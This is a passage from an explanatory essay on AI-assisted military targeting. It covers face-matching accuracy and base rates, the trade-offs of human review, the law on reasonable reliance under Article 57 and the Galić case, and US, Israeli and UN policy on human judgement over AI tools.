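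It is fair to object that people are fallible, but 97.53 percent is the wrong threshold. The figure matches a well-known result for people comparing pairs of cropped news photographs, half of which showed the same person. It is the share of correct answers across a whole test, so it can't be compared with the confidence score for a single match. Suppose software is right about 97.53 percent of matching pairs and 97.53 percent of non-matching ones. It is then about 39 times as likely to report a match for the right person as for the wrong one. If a man had a 1 in 100 chance of being the person sought before the match, he has only about a 29 percent chance after it.

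Even software that is better than people can benefit from a human check. Suppose it reports 1,000 matches, of which 980 are right. A reviewer rejects 16 of the 20 wrong matches, but also 49 of the right ones. The army is left with 931 correct matches and 4 wrong ones, so the share of wrong matches falls from 2 percent to 0.4. The check also causes 49 missed targets and some delay. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the same ratio as before, between the harm of attacking a civilian and the harm of missing a target. At 10 to 1 it clearly is, because it prevents 160 units of harm and causes 49, assuming that the 16 are civilians.

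A fair comparison would test people and software separately and together, using the same field images under the same time pressure, and count both false matches and misses. To compare judgments about whether someone is a fighter, testers would also need analysts' own probability estimates, which they could check in the same way the Canadian forecasts were checked. Showing that soldiers make mistakes isn't enough, because the software might make more of them, or make the same ones much faster.

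The law applies the same standard to human and machine error. The duties in Article 57 fall on the people who plan or decide on an attack, whatever tools they use. In the *Galić* case, an international tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes a similar test from Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Corn said investigators of the Minab strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved.

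A commander may need different grounds for relying on software than for relying on an analyst. He can ask an analyst how she knows, and can notice if she hesitates. With software, he needs to know how often it has been right in similar conditions, and if nobody has tested that, he has little basis for relying on its percentage. Corn made the related point that an army needs confidence that an autonomous weapon will stay within the law of targeting.

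### State policies and the UN talks

US policy requires human judgement but doesn't specify how much. A 2023 Pentagon directive, which Lyngaas reported was still in effect in 2026, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", and a Pentagon official said that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command. Both statements concern who decides, not how accurate the software must be before someone may rely on it.

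Lyngaas writes that the law makes commanders responsible but places no other explicit limits on where armies can use AI in the steps leading to a strike. The AI company Anthropic tried to limit how the military uses its models and ended up in a legal battle with the Pentagon. Corn described the government's approach as sprinting with scissors. Israel's stated policy requires analysts to verify each target independently, and the public part of the policy doesn't set a minimum percentage of certainty either.

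The main UN talks concern autonomous weapons. A group of government experts meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in late 2026. It works by consensus, so a single state can block the result. The group has focused on weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, and on keeping "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over them. Software that shows a person a score of 90 and waits for approval is largely outside the scope of these talks. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution that began a broader discussion of military AI. That discussion could cover such software, but a resolution can't by itself bind states to a minimum level of certainty.
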